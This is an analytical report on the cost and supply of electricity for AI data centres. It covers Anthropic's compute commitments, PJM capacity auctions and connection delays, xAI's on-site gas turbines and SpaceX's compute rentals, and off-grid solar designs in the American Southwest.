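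Anthropic responds to this worry by saying that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it had computing to meet, and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Its sales support this, since existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Anthropic is also unlikely to have rented $5.0 billion of expensive compute in a quarter if it had capacity to spare.

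But this evidence is about demand in 2026, and the heaviest payments don't start until late 2027. Anthropic also had to cut some of its prices in the third quarter. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers could use all the computing Anthropic has and still not pay enough to cover its cost.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows what it will earn. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to beat nine times in ten. This is cautious if the forecasts are good, but no one has much experience forecasting for a company whose quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Anthropic's commitments have also risen more than eightfold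 since the end of December 2025.

Ordering too little or too much compute could be expensive for Anthropic. If short-term compute costs twice as much as long-term compute, Anthropic paid an extra $2.5 billion in the third quarter because it had ordered too little, an annual rate of $10 billion. If it ordered too much and a tenth of its capacity stood idle between late 2027 and 2030, it would waste about $12 billion a year. If demand falls, Anthropic can stop paying extra for short-term compute within months, but it would have to keep paying for much of the idle capacity for years.

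## The PJM grid: capacity prices and slow connections

On PJM, the largest power grid in the United States, the price of keeping enough power plants available has risen elevenfold since the auction for 2024/25. The increase adds a little over 1% to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, but it can add more than a tenth to a household's electricity bill. Waiting years for a connection costs the data centre much more than the price increase does.

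PJM Interconnection runs the grid that serves 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It manages the flow of power and the markets for it, while other companies own the power plants and lines. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

### How the capacity auction works

A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand during the few hours a year when it peaks, and some of those plants earn little from selling energy the rest of the time. PJM therefore pays plants to be available, on top of what they earn from selling energy. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short only about once in ten years, and holds an auction to buy that much capacity. The reserve target for 2028/29 was 20%.

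In PJM's capacity auction, plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM counts only the output it can rely on when the grid is under most strain. It takes the cheapest offers first but generally pays every accepted plant the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. Electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead, but it held the last two only about two years ahead.

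When power plants are scarce, a little extra demand can raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, found that data centres increased the amount of capacity PJM bought in the 2026/27 auction by 0.7% and the total cost by 82%.

The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column is based on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

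| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Special price cap | Total cost | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | none | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | none | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

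Data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). In 2025/26, capacity prices were higher in the zones around Baltimore and in Virginia than in the rest of PJM.

The percentages fall because of limits on the price, not because data centres matter less. The cap followed a complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and came with a price floor of about $175. The cap limits the price with data centres, and the floor limits how far it could fall without them, so the estimated difference shrinks. Based on figures from Lahvis and colleagues, data centres would have accounted for about 74% of the cost in both 2026/27 and 2027/28 if there had been no cap or floor.

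PJM estimates that without the cap, the 2028/29 price would have been about $555 in most of its territory and $777 around Chicago. The total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher, but PJM would have obtained only 77 megawatts more capacity. This estimate assumes plant owners would have made the same offers. Higher prices might still have encouraged new plants in later years.

### What the price means for a data centre and a household

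At $330 per megawatt-day, one gigawatt of capacity costs 1,000 × $330 × 365, or about $120 million a year. That is 1.4% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost in Epoch AI's data centre model. At the 2024/25 price, the same capacity cost about $11 million. Cooling raises the modelled site's peak to 1.14 gigawatts, and PJM requires 0.94 megawatts of reliable capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, so the site's full charge would be about $129 million. At the uncapped price of $555, a gigawatt would cost about $203 million, or 2.4% of the yearly total.

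A household that draws 2 kilowatts at peak demand would pay about $20 a month for capacity at $330 per megawatt-day, compared with less than $2 at the 2024/25 price. The increase would be about 12% of a current monthly bill of $150. By the monitor's estimate for 2028/29, data centres account for almost $8 of the $20.

Electricity bills depend on local rates and how far ahead suppliers buy power. Average bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17 to 20% in 2025, and capacity prices were only part of the reason. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, says data centres have also raised the cost of energy and transmission.

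### Why a connection takes years

A company that wants to connect a data centre first applies to the local utility. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra load at peak times, including when a line or transformer fails. If they couldn't, new equipment has to be designed and built. A large data centre that wants uninterrupted grid service would probably have to wait for all the necessary upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that its largest new customers could wait up to seven years.

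The wait for transformers is one cause of delay. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at about two and a half years in 2025. New transmission lines can take longer because they need land and permits along the whole route. PJM reports that late transmission upgrades significantly affected how much power its mid-Atlantic and Virginia zones could import in the 2028/29 auction.

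New power plants have to wait for a connection too. PJM used to study applications one at a time, but it received too many to keep up with, many of them speculative. It now studies projects in groups and asks developers for larger deposits as projects advance. The first full round under the new rules attracted 811 projects totalling 220 gigawatts, so developers still want to build. But even with a grid agreement, they may still have to wait for permits or turbines. The waiting times below come mostly from studies cited by Lahvis and colleagues, and some of the waits can overlap.

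| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Bringing a data centre into operation | 2–3 years |
| Grid application to agreement, gas plant in PJM | 7.4 years on average |
| Planning and permits, gas and other conventional plants | at least 3.5 years |
| Planning and permits, solar, wind and batteries | 2–8 years |
| Ordering and building a large, efficient gas plant | 5 years or more |
| Delivery of a large transformer | about 2.5 years |

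Gas turbines are scarce worldwide. Orders stood at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when manufacturers could make only 60 to 70 gigawatts. The three main manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they have lost money on past booms. Large gas plants due in 2026 and 2027 cost $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt, but by early 2026 some estimates for newly planned plants had reached about $3,000.

High capacity prices have therefore brought in few new plants. In the 2028/29 auction, PJM obtained only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, and fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target. The previous auction was the first in which the grid as a whole fell short. PJM (2026) says the shortfall raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't make them certain, because the grid still has a reserve of 14.7%.

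The auction also sets a price for only one year, while a plant takes decades to repay its cost. PJM calculated that a new gas plant would need $663 to $813 per megawatt-day in its first year, but it assumed construction costs that are now too low. The price cap of $325 protects households, but it is less than half of what a new plant would need.

A data centre could easily afford to pay more than $325 per megawatt-day for capacity. At $330, a 100-megawatt site pays about $12 million a year, which it would earn in less than two days at the revenue in the Carnegie model. But paying for capacity doesn't speed up a connection, which is why some companies build their own gas plants.

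### Who should pay

The monitor argues that other customers are subsidising data centres. Every customer pays the higher capacity price, even though most did not cause the new demand. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in capacity costs the monitor attributed to data centres for 2027/28 was for sites that hadn't yet been built.

Data centres can also lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the lines cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre that used another 7 billion kilowatt-hours would reduce this to about 6 cents, if it needed no new lines and paid the same rate. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states with faster growth in electricity demand tended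 to have smaller price increases.

Both arguments can be right, because the first applies to a grid that is short of capacity and the second to a grid with capacity to spare. At the moment, the cost of scarcity in PJM is probably larger than the saving on existing lines. When plants are scarce, a new data centre raises the price of about 138,000 megawatts of capacity, so the saving would have to be very large to make up for it.

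Utilities have responded with special tariffs. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has required new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This keeps other customers from paying for lines built for a data centre that never opens, but it doesn't stop capacity prices from rising.

In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres, and Anthropic has made a similar promise. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

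PJM plans a one-off purchase of extra capacity called the Reliability Backstop. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, accepted most of the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months. Its concerns were mainly about how to divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM now proposes to start buying in March 2027 and to offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*). It would charge each zone according to the growth of its large users.

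Households could still pay part of this. Under the July version of the plan, if a state had no rules for charging new data centres, PJM could have spread the cost among all the suppliers in a zone. With 15-year contracts, other customers could also be left paying for a power plant if a data centre closes or never opens.

Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, said in July 2026 that growing community opposition had led to some major data centre projects being cancelled, and that states were considering new taxes and moratoriums. It warned that this could make lending to data centres riskier.

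### Cutting data centres' power at peak times

A grid that is short of power plants for a few hours a year may have plenty of power the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times. For a data centre, that equals about 22 hours at full load.

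If a one-gigawatt site earned ten times as much as the 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model, 22 hours without power would cost it about $60 million in revenue, and connecting a year late would cost it about $5.4 billion. Accepting power cuts would therefore be worthwhile if it got the site connected much sooner. During a cut, the owner could keep some machines running on batteries or generators, or pause training while continuing to serve customers. But the Duke estimate is mainly about peak demand for the whole grid, and cuts for a few hours don't remove the need for a new line if the local one is full most of the day.

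In July 2026 PJM proposed making such cuts compulsory for new data centres that didn't bring their own new supply. From June 2027, it would have cut their power before using its emergency measures for other customers. FERC rejected the plan in October, according to the investor newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed contrasts the plan with a private deal that week between Google and the power company Constellation, which will add 890 megawatts of nuclear supply.

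Voluntary arrangements are further along. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer more kinds of grid service to data centres beside power plants. One lets a site use the grid while it waits for upgrades, as long as it accepts interruptions.

### Is the shortage overstated?

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2026 that American data centres will use between 521 and 843 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2030, an average of about 59 to 96 gigawatts. In 2025, the International Energy Agency had forecast a lower figure for 2030, about 420 terawatt-hours. The difference between Berkeley's low and high projections is enough electricity for about 45 sites like the one in Epoch AI's model.

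PJM expects its summer peak to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts in 2030. It expected data centres to account for about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth it forecast from 2024 to 2030. PJM estimates that data centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

These forecasts rely on what developers tell utilities, and a developer can ask several utilities for power while planning to build only one site. Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after it introduced its tariff. PJM's forecast of extra demand from large users in the summer of 2025 was 14% too low around Chicago and 12% too low in Dominion's zone, but in three other zones none of the extra demand appeared.

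*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, attributes much of the rise in bills to PJM's modelling and auction design. SemiAnalysis rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimates that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of the grid, so it benefits if people distrust PJM's. Its argument is compatible with the monitor's, since a flawed auction could increase the effect of new data centres on prices.

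The strongest recent evidence that PJM overestimated its shortage came in November 2026, when analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said that the backstop purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 after utilities lowered their forecasts for large users (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum price of $555 per megawatt-day for 15 years, 6,800 megawatts would cost about $20.7 billion and 630 megawatts about $1.9 billion. Buying the larger amount when PJM needed only the smaller could waste almost $19 billion.

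Slow connections can lower the forecast. If a developer can't get a transformer until 2030, its site drops out of the forecast for 2028/29 even though the developer still wants the power. PJM may need fewer new plants for that year than it thought, while companies with chips ready to install still wait for substations and lines.

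## xAI's Colossus: power built on site and computing rented out

xAI got its first large data centre running in about four months by generating electricity on site instead of waiting for the grid. Power of this kind can cost twice as much as grid power. But at the rents xAI's owner now charges for computing, about eight days of rent would pay for a year of the extra cost. Fast power didn't make the business profitable by itself, though. xAI's part of SpaceX lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and made a profit only after SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, began renting computers to rivals.

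### Power without waiting for the grid

xAI makes the Grok models and has two large sites around Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II. The first part of Colossus started up after 122 days and the first part of Colossus II after 91, according to SpaceX's share prospectus of June 2026. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison is a little generous, because xAI put Colossus in an existing factory building and the 122 and 91 days cover only the first machines at each site. Still, the two sites had about 1 gigawatt of computers by March 2026, up from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024. By the middle of the year they had 1.4 gigawatts, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

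Much of the power comes from gas turbines, some small enough to arrive by truck. The sites also have large batteries to even out changes in demand. When thousands of chips start or finish a training step together, their power draw can change within seconds, faster than a turbine can easily adjust. SpaceX says that in 2026 it completed the first gigawatt-scale installation of Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries.

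The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts of grid power for Colossus in November 2024, when the first machines were already running. That is about half of what the site can use. SpaceX says it still relies "significantly" on gas, so its growth depends on gas prices, the supply of turbines and whether regulators allow them.

### The dispute over permits

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. In Memphis, environmental groups complained that xAI was running turbines without air permits. The company said temporary turbines didn't need permits in their first year. The county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

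The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line, where turbines generate power for Colossus II. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. The alleged emissions are more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

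xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, that the turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, and that the law allowing citizens to bring such cases is unconstitutional. The judge rejected all three arguments on October 30, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law.

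The federal government has sided with xAI. In June 2026 it asked to join the NAACP's air permit suit against the company as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP couldn't continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The judge refused. The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, replies that citizen suits are often a last resort when regulators fail to act (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

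If the NAACP is right, xAI was fast partly because it didn't wait for permits, and other companies couldn't safely do the same. Planning and permits for a conventional power plant in PJM's territory take at least three and a half years. A court order to stop the turbines would leave expensive chips without power.

### The cost of gas power made on site

On-site gas power costs about the same as grid power if the generators run for many years, and about twice as much if the owner uses them for only three years. The estimate below is based on the generators that Anthropic reportedly ordered, at $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts, or $2,000 per kilowatt. It assumes a 9% return for investors and an average load of 71%, so each kilowatt of capacity produces about 6,200 kilowatt-hours a year.

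| Cents per kilowatt-hour | Used for 14 years | Used for 3 years, no resale |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| Gas at $4 per million Btu | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Maintenance | about 1 | about 1 |
| Total | about 8.6 | about 17 |
| Grid power in Epoch AI's model | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The gas price and maintenance cost are assumptions. Each $1 increase in the gas price adds a little under 1 cent. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, and having 25% more generators would add 1 cent to the first total and 3 cents to the second. Installation, pipelines and pollution controls cost extra, and small turbines burn more gas than the engines assumed here.

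The three-year case applies to a company that needs power only until it can connect to the grid. It is also the more pessimistic case, because turbines are scarce and the owner could probably sell them or move them to another site.

### What rivals pay for Colossus

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the two sites, with a lower fee in May and June. After three months, either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX had spare capacity partly because it had trouble using Colossus for Grok. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had delays sending data between Colossus and its other data centres, and that the chips didn't match.

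The deal's maximum value then grew to $84.5 billion by September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), and to $120.5 billion by late October. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, when SpaceX is due to have delivered all the capacity. The 90-day clause remains, but neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

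According to a filing quoted in *SpaceX* (robonomics), Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. The deal also allowed Google to leave if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by the end of September, with a one-month grace period (The Straits Times, *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google*, 2026). Reflection AI, a smaller AI developer, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, 2026).

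These rents are high for such large customers. Anthropic's first agreement works out to about $5.27 per chip per hour, compared with posted prices of about $3.39 for an H100 and $4.95 for a B200. Google's rent is about $11.46 per chip per hour, perhaps because it gets newer chips.

SpaceX hasn't said how much power Anthropic's 325,000 chips draw, so the rent per megawatt is an estimate. Anthropic first announced a part of the deal covering more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts. If the other 105,000 chips draw the same power each, the total is about 440 megawatts and the rent is $34 million per megawatt a year. If those 105,000 are all GB200s, which need more power, Bernstein's figures suggest a total of about 550 megawatts and a rent of $27 million per megawatt a year.

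That is three to four times the $8.5 million per megawatt that a typical American data centre costs each year in Epoch AI's model. At least one very large customer has therefore paid slightly more than the roughly $24 million in revenue that the Carnegie paper assumes for a new site, an estimate that had looked optimistic.

### Twice the price or a year idle

Suppose a company has filled a one-gigawatt data centre with chips but can't connect it to the grid for a year. It can generate its own power at twice the grid price or leave the chips switched off. This comparison uses the lower estimate of the rent in Anthropic's first agreement.

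| One gigawatt for one year | Cost |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of power at twice the grid price | $0.6 billion |
| Yearly capital cost of the idle servers, network and building | $7.6 billion |
| Rent lost | about $27 billion |

The extra power cost is about 2% of the rent lost by waiting. Today's rents reflect a shortage of computing and may not last. But even if the company ignored rent and counted only the money wasted on idle equipment, the extra power cost would have to be 13 times as high before waiting became the better choice.

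A company that expects the delay can order its chips later and lose much less. In the Carnegie model, opening a year late costs only about a quarter more than paying double for power throughout the site's life. Expensive power is therefore well worth paying for during the year or two before the site gets a grid connection, but paying for it permanently is only slightly better than waiting a year.

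All of this assumes that the company has customers for its computing. In 2025 xAI had the power but few customers.

### The accounts before and after the rentals

SpaceX reports xAI and the social network X as one segment, recently renamed from Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence. In 2025 the segment had $3.2 billion in revenue, much of it from X's advertising and subscriptions. It had an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion. In early 2026 its revenue was still about a third lower than Twitter's alone had been before Musk bought it and renamed it X, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

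Electricity accounts for little of the 2025 loss. The segment's computing grew from 0.3 to 0.8 gigawatts over the year, so it averaged roughly 0.55. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that much computing would use about $325 million of grid electricity a year. Even at twice the price, the bill would be $650 million, a tenth of the loss. Research and development spending alone rose by $3.9 billion, including $1.7 billion of extra depreciation on chips.

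The segment's results changed within two quarters of the first Anthropic agreement. Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. The last column shows what the result would have been without that customer's payments, assuming the same costs.

| $ billion | Revenue | From Customer B | Operating result | Without Customer B |
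|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.20 | | −6.36 | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.82 | | −2.47 | |
| Second quarter | 2.56 | about 1.5 | −1.26 | about −2.8 |
| Third quarter | 7.56 | about 5.0 | 0.43 | about −4.6 |

Anthropic therefore accounted for two-thirds of the segment's revenue in the third quarter and more than all of its profit. The purchase of Cursor, a coding tool, and wider use of Grok also helped, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The last column makes the segment look somewhat worse than it should, since SpaceX would probably have built less without a tenant.

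SpaceX's revenue from Customer B that quarter almost exactly matched Anthropic's spending on short-term compute, so SpaceX probably supplied most of that compute and profited from Anthropic's shortage.

The segment has to pay for training Grok, for staff, and for equipment that doesn't yet earn rent, which helps explain why its operating profit was only $431 million when the rent is three or four times the cost of a typical data centre. Its capital spending in the quarter was $16.4 billion, more than in the whole of 2025 and 38 times its operating profit.

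### Starlink, a bridge loan and a share sale

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, paid for some of this. The segment that includes Starlink had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, about a third of what the AI segment spent on buildings and equipment. Its profit rose to $2.37 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). But AI spending grew much faster, and that profit covered only about a seventh of it.

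SpaceX filled the gap by borrowing and selling shares. It took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be repaid once the borrower raises longer-term money. Its total debt was $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first three months of the year, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). At that rate, the cash would have run out before the end of the year.

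In June SpaceX offered the public $75 billion of shares and expected to receive $74.4 billion after fees. It spent $19.6 billion on buildings and equipment across all its businesses in the third quarter, a rate that would use up the money from the share sale in less than a year. Gerut cites analysts who expect SpaceX's capital spending to reach $197.4 billion in 2028.

SpaceX's management wants up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027 but considers about 15 more realistic, according to S&P Global (2026). Bernstein estimates that everything except computing hardware costs $15 billion per gigawatt, so going from 1.4 to 15 gigawatts would cost about $200 billion before hardware. SpaceX says it builds for considerably less than the industry average, which would lower the total. It also plans to put some of its later computing in orbit.

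SpaceX's rental contracts are harder to borrow against than the long leases Anthropic signs with developers, because SpaceX's largest tenant can leave within months. This is one reason SpaceX needs shareholders and Starlink to bear so much of the risk.

### If Anthropic left

From December, Anthropic's rent will be about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can, one agreement will end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. Anthropic is therefore firmly committed to paying less than $19 billion of the $120.5 billion headline figure from December onwards.

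Anthropic has good reasons to consider leaving. At its third-quarter revenue, the rent would take about 55% of what it brings in, and it is arranging cheaper long-term computing that will start to replace what it rents from SpaceX. But it will probably stay as long as it can't meet customer demand without the rented computing.

SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it isn't substantially dependent on Anthropic. It argued that it could use the capacity for its own models or, because of the shortage, easily rent it to others. Musk wrote on X that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The Google and Reflection AI agreements support SpaceX's argument, since both came within weeks of the first Anthropic deal. SpaceX could also cut its prices. At the lower estimate of $27 million per megawatt, the rent could fall by about two-thirds and still cover the full cost of a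 typical site, even with power at twice the grid price.

But SpaceX made that argument when Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month. To replace $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would need more than three new customers the size of Google, or 20 the size of Reflection AI. Finding them would be hardest if Anthropic left because demand for AI had fallen. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok instead, but Grok would have to earn far more than it does now to replace the rent.

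Switching the machines off would save little, because electricity is only about 13% of a typical data centre's yearly cost, even at twice the grid price. The turbines would be easier to move or resell than the buildings, so the on-site power plant might be one of the less risky parts of the investment.

The risk grows as SpaceX expands. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX expects revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from computing infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts running. If that is a yearly figure, it works out to $30 million to $50 million per megawatt, at or above what Anthropic paid under its first agreement. To earn that much, SpaceX would have to keep charging shortage prices while adding several times its present capacity to the market. If competition pushed rents down to Epoch AI's estimate of a typical site's cost, the same 10 gigawatts would bring in $85 billion.

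## Off-grid solar data centres on Earth

A data centre with its own solar farm can also avoid the wait for a grid connection. In the American Southwest, power that is about 90% solar would cost roughly 11 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8 or 9 cents for grid power or on-site gas. The difference would add 2 to 6% to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Many AI companies could afford that, but nearly all have chosen gas.

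### The 2024 design

In December 2024 Kyle Baranko and four co-authors from the payments company Stripe, the software firm Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids published *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a proposal for off-grid AI data centres. Solar panels would power the site by day and charge lithium-ion batteries for the night. Gas generators would take over when solar and batteries fall short. Scale Microgrids develops projects of this kind, so it would gain if the idea were widely adopted.

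The cost calculator behind the proposal is public, and Ecosyste.ms' *offgridai* describes how it works. The calculator uses weather data for a chosen place to estimate the panels' output, then simulates how power flows between the panels, batteries, generators and data centre. It then works out each year's costs and an average cost per megawatt-hour. The example is a 100-megawatt data centre near El Paso with 250 megawatts of panels, 100 megawatts of batteries and 125 megawatts of gas generators. The generators could run the whole site alone, so the solar farm saves fuel but not the cost of a gas plant.

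Baranko and colleagues modelled thousands of combinations and summarise the results in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. A site with 44% solar power costs almost the same as one that runs only on gas, while 90% solar costs $23 more per megawatt-hour (2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour). On-site gas power costs about 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour if the generators run for 14 years, which would put the 90% design at 10.9 cents.

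Supplying the first 44% of the site's power from solar is cheap because the site can use most of that power as the panels produce it. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) prices a solar farm in West Texas at $1,118 per kilowatt. With a 9% return over 25 years, its power costs about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, including upkeep. The gas it replaces costs about 3.4 cents, so solar adds little to the total cost when it supplies less than half of the power.

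These sites need a lot of land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a site from the proposal that uses a steady 500 megawatts. Its panels cover 19.7 square miles, slightly less than the area of Manhattan, while the batteries cover 0.12 square miles and the gas plant 0.04. The one-gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model draws 0.81 gigawatts on average, so it would need about 32 square miles. Baranko and colleagues found room for 1,200 gigawatts of such sites in the Southwest.

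Estimates of the building time vary. McKibben's *Three small Christmas presents* quotes the original estimate of around two years, made up of one to two years for land and permits and one to two years for construction. Those stages would take two to four years in total unless they overlap. In 2025 the team that made that estimate said 12 to 18 months was possible with quick approvals. An expert consulted for *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of 16 to 24 months for a large solar and battery project. Two years therefore seems reasonable for an ordinary solar farm, but a one-gigawatt data centre would need several gigawatts of panels.

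### One cloudy week

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its 400 megawatts of panels produce about 2,700 megawatt-hours on an average West Texas day, and its batteries hold enough to last the night (about 1,400 megawatt-hours). If five cloudy days cut the panels' output to 1,200 megawatt-hours a day, the site falls short by 6,000 megawatt-hours, ignoring battery losses. That is only 0.7% of what it uses in a year.

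Covering those five days with extra batteries would cost $1.26 billion at S&P Global's price of $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage. Doubling the number of panels would cover them for about $450 million. A 50-megawatt gas plant would cover them for about $100 million, at the price per kilowatt of the generators Anthropic reportedly ordered.

The extra batteries are poor value because they would hardly be used. A battery that empties every day for 14 years delivers its full charge about 5,000 times, so its purchase price works out to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour delivered. One that empties once a year delivers its full charge only 14 times over the same period, which raises the figure to $15.

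A site without gas therefore has to buy far more panels than it usually needs. Newkirk and colleagues designed one in southern California for 50,000 chips, with a peak load of 65 megawatts. Their design has 447 megawatts of panels and enough batteries to supply the peak load for 16 hours. At a similar site in Albuquerque, the panels' peak output is eight times the load, and most of the midday power goes to waste.

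The cost of off-grid solar power depends much more on the worst five days of the year than on total sunshine. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

Hydrogen might be a cheaper way to store power for months. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) estimates that adding it would save a one-gigawatt site $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. But the hydrogen has to be stored in underground salt caverns, which limits where such a site could be built.

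### What newer prices do to the estimate

S&P Global compared two ways of powering a 627-megawatt data centre in West Texas from 2028. Solar panels and batteries would cost 13 cents per kilowatt-hour before any tax credits, compared with 6.1 cents for a large, efficient gas plant. The solar design is based on average sunshine, so it would fall short during long cloudy spells. Adding gas generators large enough to run the whole site would raise the cost by about 3 cents, to about 16 cents. That total is probably a little high, because a site with generators could use fewer batteries.

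Some newer estimates suggest that the gas plant would cost $3,000 per kilowatt, rather than the $2,293 that S&P Global assumes. That would add only about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to the cost of its power, which is far too little to close the gap.

Newkirk and colleagues leave out gas and require the solar site to meet its full load in 99% of hours. Power then costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in the sunniest places and 27 cents in West Texas, in 2022 dollars. Both figures are for a site that distributes direct current, which panels produce and chips use. This avoids the cost and losses of converting the power to alternating current and back, but some of the equipment isn't on the market yet. With ordinary equipment, the West Texas figure is 33 cents.

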